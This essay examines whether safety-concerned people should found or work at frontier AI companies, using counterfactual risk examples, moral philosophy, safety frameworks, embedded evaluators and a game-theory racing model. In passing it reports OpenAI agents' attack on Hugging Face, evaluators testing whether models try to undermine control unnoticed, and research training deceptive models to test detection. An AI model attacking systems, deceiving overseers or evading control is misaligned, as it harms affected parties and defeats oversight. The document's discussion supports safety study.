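Outsiders can observe some of the differences between AI companies. Coxon had worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he could compare them better than most. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood them well. This supports Anthropic's view of its rival, but Coxon also wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and even the best available company can still be too dangerous.

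Carlsmith prefers Anthropic to some of its competitors because he thinks better of its attitude to safety. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He believes that Anthropic is unusually likely to do helpful things that only a frontier company can do well, but he is wary of any hope that depends on it doing them when they would cripple its business. He also says that it is not immune to the pressures of a race.

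A company building AI has trouble judging whether a rival would be worse. Its leaders know their own intentions but have to guess at a rival's from what it says and does. They also have to predict how their own company will behave years ahead, under more pressure and perhaps different owners. DeepMind's founders could have said in good faith in 2014 that selling to Google put their technology in safer hands than a rival's, but they couldn't know that the ban on military use wouldn't last.

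The builder's character matters less for loss of control than for misuse, or for the danger that one person will use AI to rule the world. Grace thinks that, on the usual argument for AI risk, people's feelings matter very little if they switch on a misaligned superintelligence. Friends of hers have replied that a rival may be less likely to use safety research, and that even a rival who solved alignment might use AI to make foolish values permanent. Both are reasons to care who builds it, but the second applies only if somebody solves alignment first.

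Several companies can sincerely believe that they are safer than their competitors, but they can't all be right if danger is measured on one scale. If every company's risk were below the average of its competitors', every company's risk would also be below the industry average, which is arithmetically impossible. The companies may avoid contradicting each other by fearing different things. Musk worried about one man controlling AGI, and Amodei's group worried about models becoming stronger without enough safety work, so each could think their own company safer by their own measure.

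The way people become founders makes the mistake more likely. Someone who thinks an existing company would do the job more safely has little reason to start another, so founders tend to be the people who trust themselves most. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that the leading AI companies ended up with leaders who could convince themselves that building superintelligence would be all right. Their confidence is therefore weak evidence that they are safer. Better evidence would come from outside evaluations of several companies on the same tests, and from how a company reacts when a rival turns out to be more careful. If it builds AI only to keep worse people from winning, it should be glad to lose to that rival.

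### Does another careful builder lower the total risk?

In a hypothetical example, developers A and B are equally likely to be first to build superintelligence. The chance of catastrophe is 30% if A is first and 20% if B is, so the overall risk is 25%. Then developer C joins, with a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is first. If each of the three now has a one-in-three chance of being first, C's entry lowers the overall risk to 20%, the average of 30, 20 and 10.

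But a new competitor may make everyone hurry, including C. Suppose the extra competition raises every developer's risk by the same number of points.

| Situation | Risk if A is first | Risk if B is first | Risk if C is first | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C stays out | 30% | 20% | – | 25% |
| C joins, and nobody hurries | 30% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| C joins, and every risk rises by 3 points | 33% | 23% | 13% | 23% |
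| C joins, and every risk rises by 5 points | 35% | 25% | 15% | 25% |
| C joins, and every risk rises by 8 points | 38% | 28% | 18% | 28% |

If the increase is more than five points, C has made things worse, although it is still by far the safest of the three. C's leaders could be right that they are more careful than their rivals and that their rivals won't stop, and still be wrong that they are helping.

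The example also leaves out where C's staff came from. Suppose they used to work for B, where they kept its risk down to 20%, and that without them it rises to 35%. The overall risk is then the average of 30, 35 and 10, which is 25% again, even though nobody is hurrying. This possibility matters in Anthropic's case because its founders left OpenAI. Carlsmith acknowledges the difficulty, saying that anyone who imagines the world without Anthropic should also try to imagine what its present staff would be doing instead.

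Another assumption is that only the first superintelligence counts. A careful winner might be able to stop others from building dangerous systems, or protect people from them. If it can't, every developer may eventually build a system that could cause a catastrophe. With the same starting figures, and if the three risks are independent, A and B together create a 44% chance of at least one catastrophe, and adding C raises it to almost 50%. However careful C is, it can then reduce the risk from A and B only by making them more careful or by defending the world against what they build. People who hope that a responsible company will win seldom explain what it would do about the other developers.

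Nobody has measured these quantities for the real companies. The rushed release of ChatGPT suggests that competition can make developers hurry, but it doesn't show how much this raises the risk of catastrophe. A careful company might also lower the figures for A and B if they copied its safety practices. A developer may be able to make a reckless rival safer without racing it. In one of Grace's simplified models, the best choice was to put everything into safety research, because the rival could use some of the results.

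Carlsmith thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, even accounting for the fact that it intensifies the race and brings powerful AI closer. He admits he is less sure of this than he would like to be. He gives no figures for the two effects, so readers can't tell how much extra competition would change his mind.

### A researcher whom the company could replace

A single employee can reason the same way as a founder. *If Anyone Builds It* describes the incentives of an OpenAI researcher who sees the danger. The researcher reasons that OpenAI will probably destroy the world with or without them, and that Google would do it if OpenAI closed, so they may as well have the salary and the prestige. The book says this explanation is too neat for most people, although it may contain some truth.

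One researcher makes only a small difference, but the stakes are so large that a small difference can matter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has 1,000 equally important researchers whose work together raises the chance of human extinction by 10 percentage points. Each researcher's share is 0.01 percentage points. In a world of eight billion people, that is 800,000 expected deaths (the number of people who would die multiplied by the added probability of extinction). If the company could hire a replacement who was 95% as productive, refusing the job would still avert 5% of those, or 40,000 expected deaths.

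If a researcher turns down a job at an AI company, the person hired instead might do it just as well or better. But companies usually offer a job first to the candidate they expect most from, so a capabilities researcher who receives an offer has some reason to think the next person on the list would advance the technology a little more slowly. A safety researcher who would be hard to replace has a reason to accept, provided the work makes the systems safer.

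Carlsmith doesn't think the decision to work at Anthropic should depend entirely on whether the company does more good than harm. By default, he says, a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing. But some people's work pushes in a better direction than the institution as a whole, and he believes this is true of several safety researchers, including Hubinger.

His own job invites an obvious objection. Most of the danger may come from systems that disobey their instructions, in which case it helps little to write better instructions. Carlsmith takes this seriously but thinks the work is worth trying. He also considers several objections to safety researchers' joining AI companies in general:

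- They could do more good outside by campaigning for capability restraint, since the companies will resist it. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but he says that someone also has to make AI safe in the time it buys, and that people inside a company can promote restraint too.
- Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety, which encourages groupthink and makes outsiders reluctant to criticize it. He calls this a real concern and accepts that he is adding to it.
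- Working there will limit what he says in public. He agreed with Anthropic that he needs its approval only when he writes about his work there, and he says that frictions or social pressure that kept him from writing as he wants would be a strong reason to leave.
- His colleagues and his shares in the company may change what he believes. He plans to stay in touch with people who disagree with Anthropic and to keep his finances such that he could afford to leave, but he recognizes that some risk remains.
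- People will take his move as an endorsement. He wrote his explanation partly to show how limited the endorsement is.

These answers are candid, but several are promises about how he will behave later, and those are as hard to check in advance as Anthropic's own promises.

### Does lowering the risk make it right to take part?

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a similar choice in 1973. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that studies chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist answers that if George refuses, the laboratory will carry on and the job will go to a man without such scruples, who would probably pursue the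 research with more zeal.

A utilitarian, who judges actions by their effects on everyone's welfare, would say George should take the job, because his family gains and the weapons research goes more slowly. In *Against Utilitarianism*, a teaching edition of his essay, Williams doubts that this could be the right answer. He thinks utilitarians leave out the important idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, calls the utilitarian doctrine he rejects "negative responsibility". Under this doctrine, people must also answer for harm that others do and they fail to prevent.

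In the invented example of the three developers, C lowers the overall risk of catastrophe from 25% to 20% by joining. But C has a one-in-three chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, so about 3.3 points of the remaining risk come from its own system. A utilitarian would count the five-point reduction as a gain. Someone who agrees with Williams would also consider that C, which could have had no part in any catastrophe, now has about a 3.3% chance of killing everyone itself.

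George resembles a replaceable employee more than a founder. There is only one job, so if he takes it, his keener rival can't. When a founder creates a new laboratory, the rival still has his own. George also does good by working less zealously than his rival would. Capabilities researchers at careful companies usually work as hard as they can, so they need a different reason to think their participation reduces the danger.

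Jonathan Glover's *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975) examines the same excuse, also using the example of a scientist who takes a job in weapons research. Glover thought that consequences matter a great deal, so he couldn't dismiss the excuse as easily as Williams could. But he saw that it would also justify working as a hired killer or a torturer. Somebody will always be willing to do those jobs, and few people think that makes it all right to take one.

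Part of Glover's answer concerns small shares of a large harm. In his example, a hundred armed bandits come to a village where a hundred people are about to eat, and each bandit steals one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. They feel guilty, so when they return a week later, each takes only one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, but they all still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. Students who discussed the paper in Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019) wondered whether such shares are often too small to make anyone's action wrong. Their doubt is reasonable for one driver's share of the smog in Los Angeles, but it is less reassuring when the total harm is human extinction.

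The principle doesn't fully answer someone who says "if I don't, someone else will". If another bandit were waiting to replace anyone who stayed home, the villagers would lose just as many beans. For such cases, Glover looked at the side effects of each choice. A scientist who refuses the weapons job can do something useful instead, while the person who takes it in his place might not have cared about doing useful work anyway. Refusing on principle may also influence colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to criticize the research without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who takes the job and deliberately works slowly has to deceive his employer every day, and the dishonesty may spread to the rest of his life.

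Glover was especially interested in what he called spirals, where the number of people who do something affects how many others do it. When people lose confidence in a currency and stop buying it, its fall frightens off more buyers. Refusals can work in the same way. Anthropic could replace Coxon, who was a researcher there, so his resignation may not have slowed its work on new models. But it led two senior colleagues to confirm his fears in public, which made a difference at least to public debate.

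Williams thought such effects would hardly matter in George's case, because few people would hear of his choice and other chemists had probably made up their minds already. But many people hear about it when someone founds an AI company, and many of them are still undecided about AI. When the founder is famous for warning about AI, others may conclude that the danger is exaggerated, or that nobody can stop AI from being built.

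Glover didn't claim that side effects always settle the question. A scientist whom nobody listens to, with a large family and no other prospects, might do more good by taking the job. In such a case, Glover didn't accept refusing just to avoid taking part in something wrong. He discussed a principle from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that falsehood might come into the world and even rule it, but not with his help. Glover admired people who live by this principle but thought they can be wrong to act on it, since others may suffer as a result. If a careful company really could reduce the risk of extinction by five percentage points, billions of people would have reason to resent its staying out to preserve its own integrity.

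### Following the policy that everyone should follow

Another way to answer George is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. If every chemist refused, the laboratory would have to close. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, thought the result of this test depends on how one describes the action. It sounds terrible if all scientists worked on chemical weapons, but if every qualified scientist took such a job only when an equally qualified one would otherwise take it, the result is much the same as when we consider George alone. Versions of the test that ignore what others will do can be dangerous. A country might disarm because it would be good if all countries did, and then be destroyed because no other country followed.

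Carlsmith considers a more sophisticated version. According to some theories of rational choice, people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons similarly. In this version, the AI race looks like a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by going ahead whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. Anthropic would want every developer to hold back, so perhaps it should hold back too.

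Carlsmith replies that some current and potential developers have said things that suggest they would charge ahead whatever anyone else did. Their decisions don't depend on the same reasoning as Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't treat its own choice as deciding theirs too. He finds it less natural to follow a policy that these developers would adopt only if they were wiser.

This is a good reply to the claim that Anthropic must stop whatever others do. It is weaker for developers who do reason alike. Pachocki at OpenAI and Amodei at Anthropic both wanted a slowdown in September 2026. If each company is waiting for the other, their choices may be linked closely enough for the argument about a shared policy to apply to them. For the reply to hold in that case, the determined racers would have to be so close a threat that the two companies couldn't safely slow down even together. How close they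 are is a factual question that can't be answered with decision theory.

### Risk without consent

Many people object that nobody has the right to impose a risk of death on billions of others who haven't agreed to it. *If Anyone Builds It* compares the AI companies with bridge engineers, who generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for human civilization at 10% to 25%. Even the lower figure is 10,000 times the engineers' limit. By that standard, a company that cut the risk from 25% to 20% would still be imposing far too much.

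A defender can say that the comparison is unfair because nobody has to cross a bridge that doesn't exist yet, while everyone already faces the risk from AI. On this view, the careful company didn't create the danger, and nearly everyone would choose a 20% risk over a 25% one. This is a strong answer if those are the only choices. But most people would presumably prefer that nobody build superintelligence until it is much safer. The companies are part of the reason people don't have that choice, and a company can't assume that the public consents to the lesser of two risks it is helping to create.

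Carlsmith largely accepts the objection. He thinks private companies should never be able to endanger all of humanity in this way, and he supports efforts to prevent it. He writes that in a wiser and better coordinated world, no company now trying to build superintelligence, including Anthropic, would be allowed to. He doesn't think it follows that Anthropic should shut down unilaterally in the actual world, though he thinks a time might come when it should.

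A reader asked Carlsmith why he hadn't signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until there was strong public support and a scientific consensus that it was safe. He replied that he supported the right kind of global prohibition and might still sign, but was unsure how much public support a safe technology should need beyond ordinary democratic decisions. His hesitation was about safe technology, whereas the builders are now imposing a risk of perhaps one in ten on people they haven't asked.

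If the only excuse for building superintelligence is that others will build it anyway, people who rely on this excuse have a strong reason to want it to stop being true. Carlsmith draws this conclusion, and thinks Anthropic should be ready to support the right sort of effort to ensure that nobody builds superintelligence until people understand much better how to do it safely. His *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* discusses capability restraint in more detail. A company that argues that others will build superintelligence anyway, while opposing every workable limit on the whole industry, helps keep its competitors in the race and then cites them as its reason to continue.

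## Making AI safer from inside a frontier company

The counterfactual argument depends on somebody worse being ready to build. Another argument, which could hold even if every rival were equally careful, is that having some of the strongest models of its own lets a company do some safety work much better, and some that it couldn't otherwise do at all. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives this as a major reason for the company's existence.

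On this view, a careful company can make everyone's AI safer without reaching superintelligence first. Dario Amodei calls the hoped-for effect a race to the top, in which one company's safety practices push competitors to match them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explained that the aim is not to finish a safe system before a rival finishes an unsafe one.

Both arguments still depend on others building frontier AI. If nobody else were, Anthropic would have no competitors to influence, and it would be studying dangers that only it was creating.

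### Research on the strongest models

In *Core views*, published in March 2023, Anthropic argued that large models differ in kind from small ones, and gave specific reasons for working with them. Some of the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model uses written principles to criticize and correct its own answers. Researchers also need to see how each method changes as models grow, because they are worried about future models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will probably require experiments on large models.

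Anthropic admitted that doing safety research on frontier models involved a difficult trade-off. Such work might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but research that Anthropic thought vital would go much more slowly if careful researchers stayed far behind the frontier.

These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but they can have access without owning a company that makes them. Outsiders can study any model that a company has released, and some have tested models before release. In late 2026 a few also began arranging to work inside the companies, on the companies' terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement under which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, can ask for more access and OpenAI decides whether to give it. A company founded to do safety research can at least set the terms of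 its own researchers' access.

The argument for working inside a frontier company is weakest in the most dangerous scenarios. Anthropic described three kinds of scenario in 2023. In optimistic ones, existing safety methods are already nearly good enough. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is plausible but enough focused work can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so people must not build one. Anthropic's job would then be to collect evidence of this and "sound the alarm". But it warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A company that learns by building might therefore get its clearest evidence only shortly before a catastrophe, when its competitors would be nearly as far along.

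### Karnofsky's defense

Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025. That July he defended the decision at length to Rob Wiblin, host of the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and has a large financial stake in the company through her, so he is not a neutral witness. But when Wiblin asked him to rate how well humanity is handling AI from 0 to 10, he said it was probably close to 0.

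Karnofsky thinks a frontier company can reduce risk by inventing safety measures with a small "safety tax", the field's term for the money, speed or usefulness a company gives up by adopting a measure. Competitors may adopt such measures even if they don't care much about catastrophe. One of his examples is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it much harder to trick a model into giving forbidden help. A company can also make responsibility an advantage in recruiting and tell the world what powerful models can do.

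He rejects the idea that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. He says too many of them don't want to slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or don't mind taking them. If Anthropic withdrew, they would say "This is awesome!", because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who want to win. He expects that progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his fears left the industry.

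Competitors would probably welcome Anthropic's exit, as almost any business would welcome losing a rival. This is weak evidence about whether the exit would make the world safer, since they could welcome it and still feel less pressure to hurry. Karnofsky's claim that most of them don't want to slow down matters more, but it now looks weaker. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably in September 2026 when Amodei called for slower AI development. This doesn't prove that either would slow down, but the leaders of two of Anthropic's main competitors now at least say they want to.

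Karnofsky's reasoning also complicates the claim that a careful company does good by hiring people who would otherwise build AI elsewhere. Jacob Coxon fits the claim, since he came to Anthropic from OpenAI. But Karnofsky expected a slight slowdown because some people work on capabilities out of concern for safety, and the field would lose their talent. These people would not otherwise be building AI for a rival, so a company that attracts them adds to the number of people making AI more capable.

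Karnofsky used Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals to show that companies can change faster than laws. The campaigners it funded asked grocers and fast-food chains to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. Once a few had agreed, many followed, and he thinks perhaps half or more of the promises have been kept. The campaign worked because the change was cheap and the protests were embarrassing. This is encouraging for people who want AI companies to adopt cheap safety measures, but the campaigners succeeded from outside the companies. The example therefore supports outside pressure on AI companies at least as well as it supports working for one. Karnofsky accepts that outside groups can do just as much good.

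### Safety frameworks

Amodei thinks the race to the top works largely through hiring. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies soon become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked this but worried that candidates may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them to seem a good fit for Anthropic. Outsiders can't check the hiring conversations, but they can see when each company adopted a practice.

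In *Core views*, Anthropic said it planned to promise not to develop models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could meet safety standards. It published the promise in September 2023 as its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since revised several times. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and Meta published its own framework in February 2025. All four tie safety measures to dangerous capabilities a model might reach.

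The order in which the companies published their policies fits Amodei's account, and the documents are too similar for this to be a coincidence. But the companies were also responding to the same outsiders. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies. The group now called METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was promoting such policies to the whole industry. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Meta published its framework about a week before that deadline. California later made frameworks compulsory for large developers. Anthropic's example is therefore most likely to have influenced OpenAI, which followed within three months and before any deadline, and least likely to explain Meta's decision.

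In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, transcribed by The Singju Post, Amodei said Anthropic had often led and caused others to follow, but added, "Not always. Sometimes they do something great and we follow them."

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's 2023 plans also included letting an independent organization evaluate its models. METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that spring, so Anthropic was not clearly ahead of OpenAI on outside evaluation. By early 2026 the practice was common enough that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

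Embedded evaluators work inside the company for a time and see things it doesn't release. On 12 September 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Amodei had promised to admit them. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Altman responded the same day with a similar promise.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. Its six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The update likened the team to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups. The table shows how much the terms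 differ.

| Evaluator | Company | Size or length | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can't veto reports, but can redact certain kinds of information |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to undermine control, and whether anyone would notice | Free conversation only with approved employees; OpenAI must confirm what they say, or Apollo must establish it independently |
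| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests | No published results on models used only internally |
| METR | OpenAI | Not given | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access centers on that run |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Not given | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce, which is taking no payment from OpenAI, says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships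 with the groups. It has also agreed to let assessors explain how its restrictions affected them, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential to the project.

Anthropic's example probably affected when Altman made his promise and how he worded it, since he made the same unusual promise on the same day. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI would have admitted evaluators without that example. Its agents' attack on Hugging Face had alarmed the public, and evaluators were pressing for access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of finished models could not have caught the problem. In late September, both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz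 noted that in November OpenAI presented its program as fulfilling the Accord and didn't mention Altman's promise.

The promise spread within a day, but two months later OpenAI had adopted only a weaker version of the practice. Races to the top generally have this weakness, because job candidates, customers and journalists can easily see that two companies both have embedded evaluators, but few will compare the terms. A company can therefore get most of the credit by copying the name of a practice and leaving out the demanding parts.

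### Warnings and laws

A frontier company can warn people about things nobody else can observe. The clearest recent case concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts what METR found in the private version of that report. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speedup above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

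METR's findings worried people in the field, as NPR reported, and some called for new regulation. A warning from inside a company is supposed to have this effect, but an outside evaluator had to make this one plain, and the public still can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment, a much broader right than the one it described in October. It said the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

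This is a respectable reason, but the argument has a problem. A frontier company has valuable evidence about the danger because it knows how to build dangerous systems, and it can't publish all of that evidence without teaching its rivals. The best it can do is show the evidence to people the public trusts. METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, has at least been willing to disagree with the company. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak survey. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

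Warnings from a company also sound like advertising to many people. Karpf pointed out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a possible market of $30 trillion. A warning that AI is terrifyingly powerful might well attract investors. It is more believable when the speaker gives something up, as Anthropic would by accepting a binding limit on its own development.

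Amodei is asking for such limits. In November he proposed a law with five main parts: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and slower progress at the frontier generally. He wants states to be free to pass stricter rules, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. Mowshowitz, often a critic, strongly agreed on both points.

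A company that already follows the rule it proposes shows that the rule is workable, which gives lawmakers a reason to listen. Karnofsky, too, thinks companies can try out policies for governments to impose later, and he sees no way to reduce the risk from AI to a low level without government. But the leading company could design rules that suit itself. Karpf's answer to who should set the pace of AI was "Not Dario Amodei". A legislature could adopt most of Amodei's proposals and still have somebody else write the details.

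### The costs of staying at the frontier

Amodei concedes that a race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". The example of developers A, B and C shows how large the benefit has to be. When C's arrival added eight percentage points to every developer's risk, the overall risk rose from 25% to 28%. To get back to 25%, C would have to persuade both A and B to copy practices that cut each developer's risk by 4.5 points. Cheap measures might achieve this if the main danger is misuse, but they are less likely to if it is a misaligned superintelligence, because no company yet knows what would work.

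Mowshowitz similarly objects that Anthropic's lead makes other companies race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices, and he thinks even the best current practices are woefully inadequate. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company can raise others' standards without leading. If being second would give Anthropic most of the same influence while speeding up AI development less, it needs another reason to be first. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but Mowshowitz thinks its record is mixed.

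Success also brings more money into the field. When a careful company shows investors that AI is profitable, they may fund a careless competitor. The companies also draw safety researchers away from universities and nonprofits, a concern that Joe Carlsmith shares. A company may even try to buy one of its own evaluators. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four evaluators, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused.

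Employees may also lose some freedom to speak. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Even without such agreements, employees can't reveal trade secrets, which may include the best evidence for their fears.

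### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Anthropic's published statements were weaker than the promise critics often say it broke, which was not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. In *Core views*, it said that it generally did not publish its capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and released it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The policy was cautious at the time but included no commitment to stay behind forever, and *Core views* also argued against falling far behind.

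The stronger promise was reportedly made in private. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that its largest version beat its peers on most common tests. People on the forum LessWrong then discussed an account that Amodei had told Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. The account is secondhand, and "meaningfully" is vague enough that releasing a model slightly better than GPT-4 a year later might not have broken such a promise.

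By 2026, Karpf could describe Anthropic as winning the race, and Amodei was explaining the advantages of leading. The evidence shows that the company once held back a model to avoid speeding up the field, and later accepted, for the sake of influence, that its lead speeds up the field. The evidence doesn't show that Anthropic broke a public promise, but people who joined or funded it because of the earlier policy have a fair complaint, whatever the exact words were.

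In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had become convinced the race to the top was no longer enough, and that companies must also improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He described the race to the top as a middle way between building AI recklessly fast and not building it, which would deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers.

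### Whether to take a job there

Karnofsky tells people who worry about AI to at least look for work on its safety, and thinks that for many of them a company like Anthropic is the best place. He says the work has become more concrete. In one kind of project, researchers train a model to be deceptive, then test whether their methods can detect the deception. There are also jobs for lawyers, security engineers and policy specialists. Because estimates of impact are so uncertain, he suggests choosing mainly by personal fit and looking for an organization whose mission and atmosphere are exciting.

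That advice is sensible for choosing between two safety jobs. It is riskier for choosing between a safety job and one that makes models more capable, because a person may fit the second perfectly and still do harm in it. Excitement is also a poor guide to whether a company is good for the world.

80,000 Hours has been more cautious than its guest. In its career review of jobs at leading AI companies, it said that such a job could be the best option for some readers but that some roles could be very harmful, and it urged people to consider the particular role carefully. In 2022 it asked people with a range of views whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances capabilities, and published their anonymous answers. Some advised against nearly all such jobs because faster progress leaves less time for safety research. Others thought that one junior employee hardly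 changes the pace and can learn skills that safety research badly needs.

The answers were written before ChatGPT, and both sides have gained evidence since. The companies now employ many more people, so a single junior hire affects the pace of AI development even less. But someone who planned in 2022 to learn for a few years and then switch to safety would have spent those years helping build systems that, by 2026, were speeding up AI research.

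## How fear of a rival changes a race

In the earlier example, the result of developer C joining A and B depended on an invented number, the points of risk that the extra competition added. Game theorists try to derive such numbers from the competitors' motives. They write down what each competitor can do and how much it values each outcome, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own.

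Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the best-known model of this kind for AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). The model is simple enough to work through by hand, and it shows how a developer can choose a large risk of disaster even though the developer would gain nothing from a disaster.

### How safe the leader can afford to be

Each team in the model has a capability, *c*, which it can't change during the race. It chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s*, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone, whatever precautions the other teams took.

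A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an *e* of 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Enmity covers only some of the fears that led people to found AI companies. Elon Musk feared that DeepMind would control AGI, which corresponds to high enmity (*e*). Dario Amodei's group worried about too little safety work, which corresponds to a belief that the rival's level of safety (*s*) was low.

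Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The follower can let the leader win, in which case it gets *s*(1 − *e*), where *s* is the leader's safety level. Or it can try to overtake. Because it starts *d* behind, it has to set its own safety more than *d* below the leader's, so it gets slightly less than *s* − *d*. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as

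*s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an *e* of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower's expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it lets the leader win and just under 0.2 if it overtakes, so it stays behind. If *e* rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The leader can be completely safe only if its lead is at least as large as *e*.

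In this result, *e* is the follower's enmity. The leader's own enmity has no effect, so even a leader with none takes an 80% risk if a hostile rival is close enough behind. Because the follower can win only by being less safe than the leader, a follower that cared only about preventing a disaster would never try to overtake.

### A newcomer close behind

Suppose the two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, and *e* is 0.5. The lead is 0.5, so the leader can be completely safe. If a third team joins with a capability of 0.7, the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety drops to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 80%, even though the third team doesn't win.

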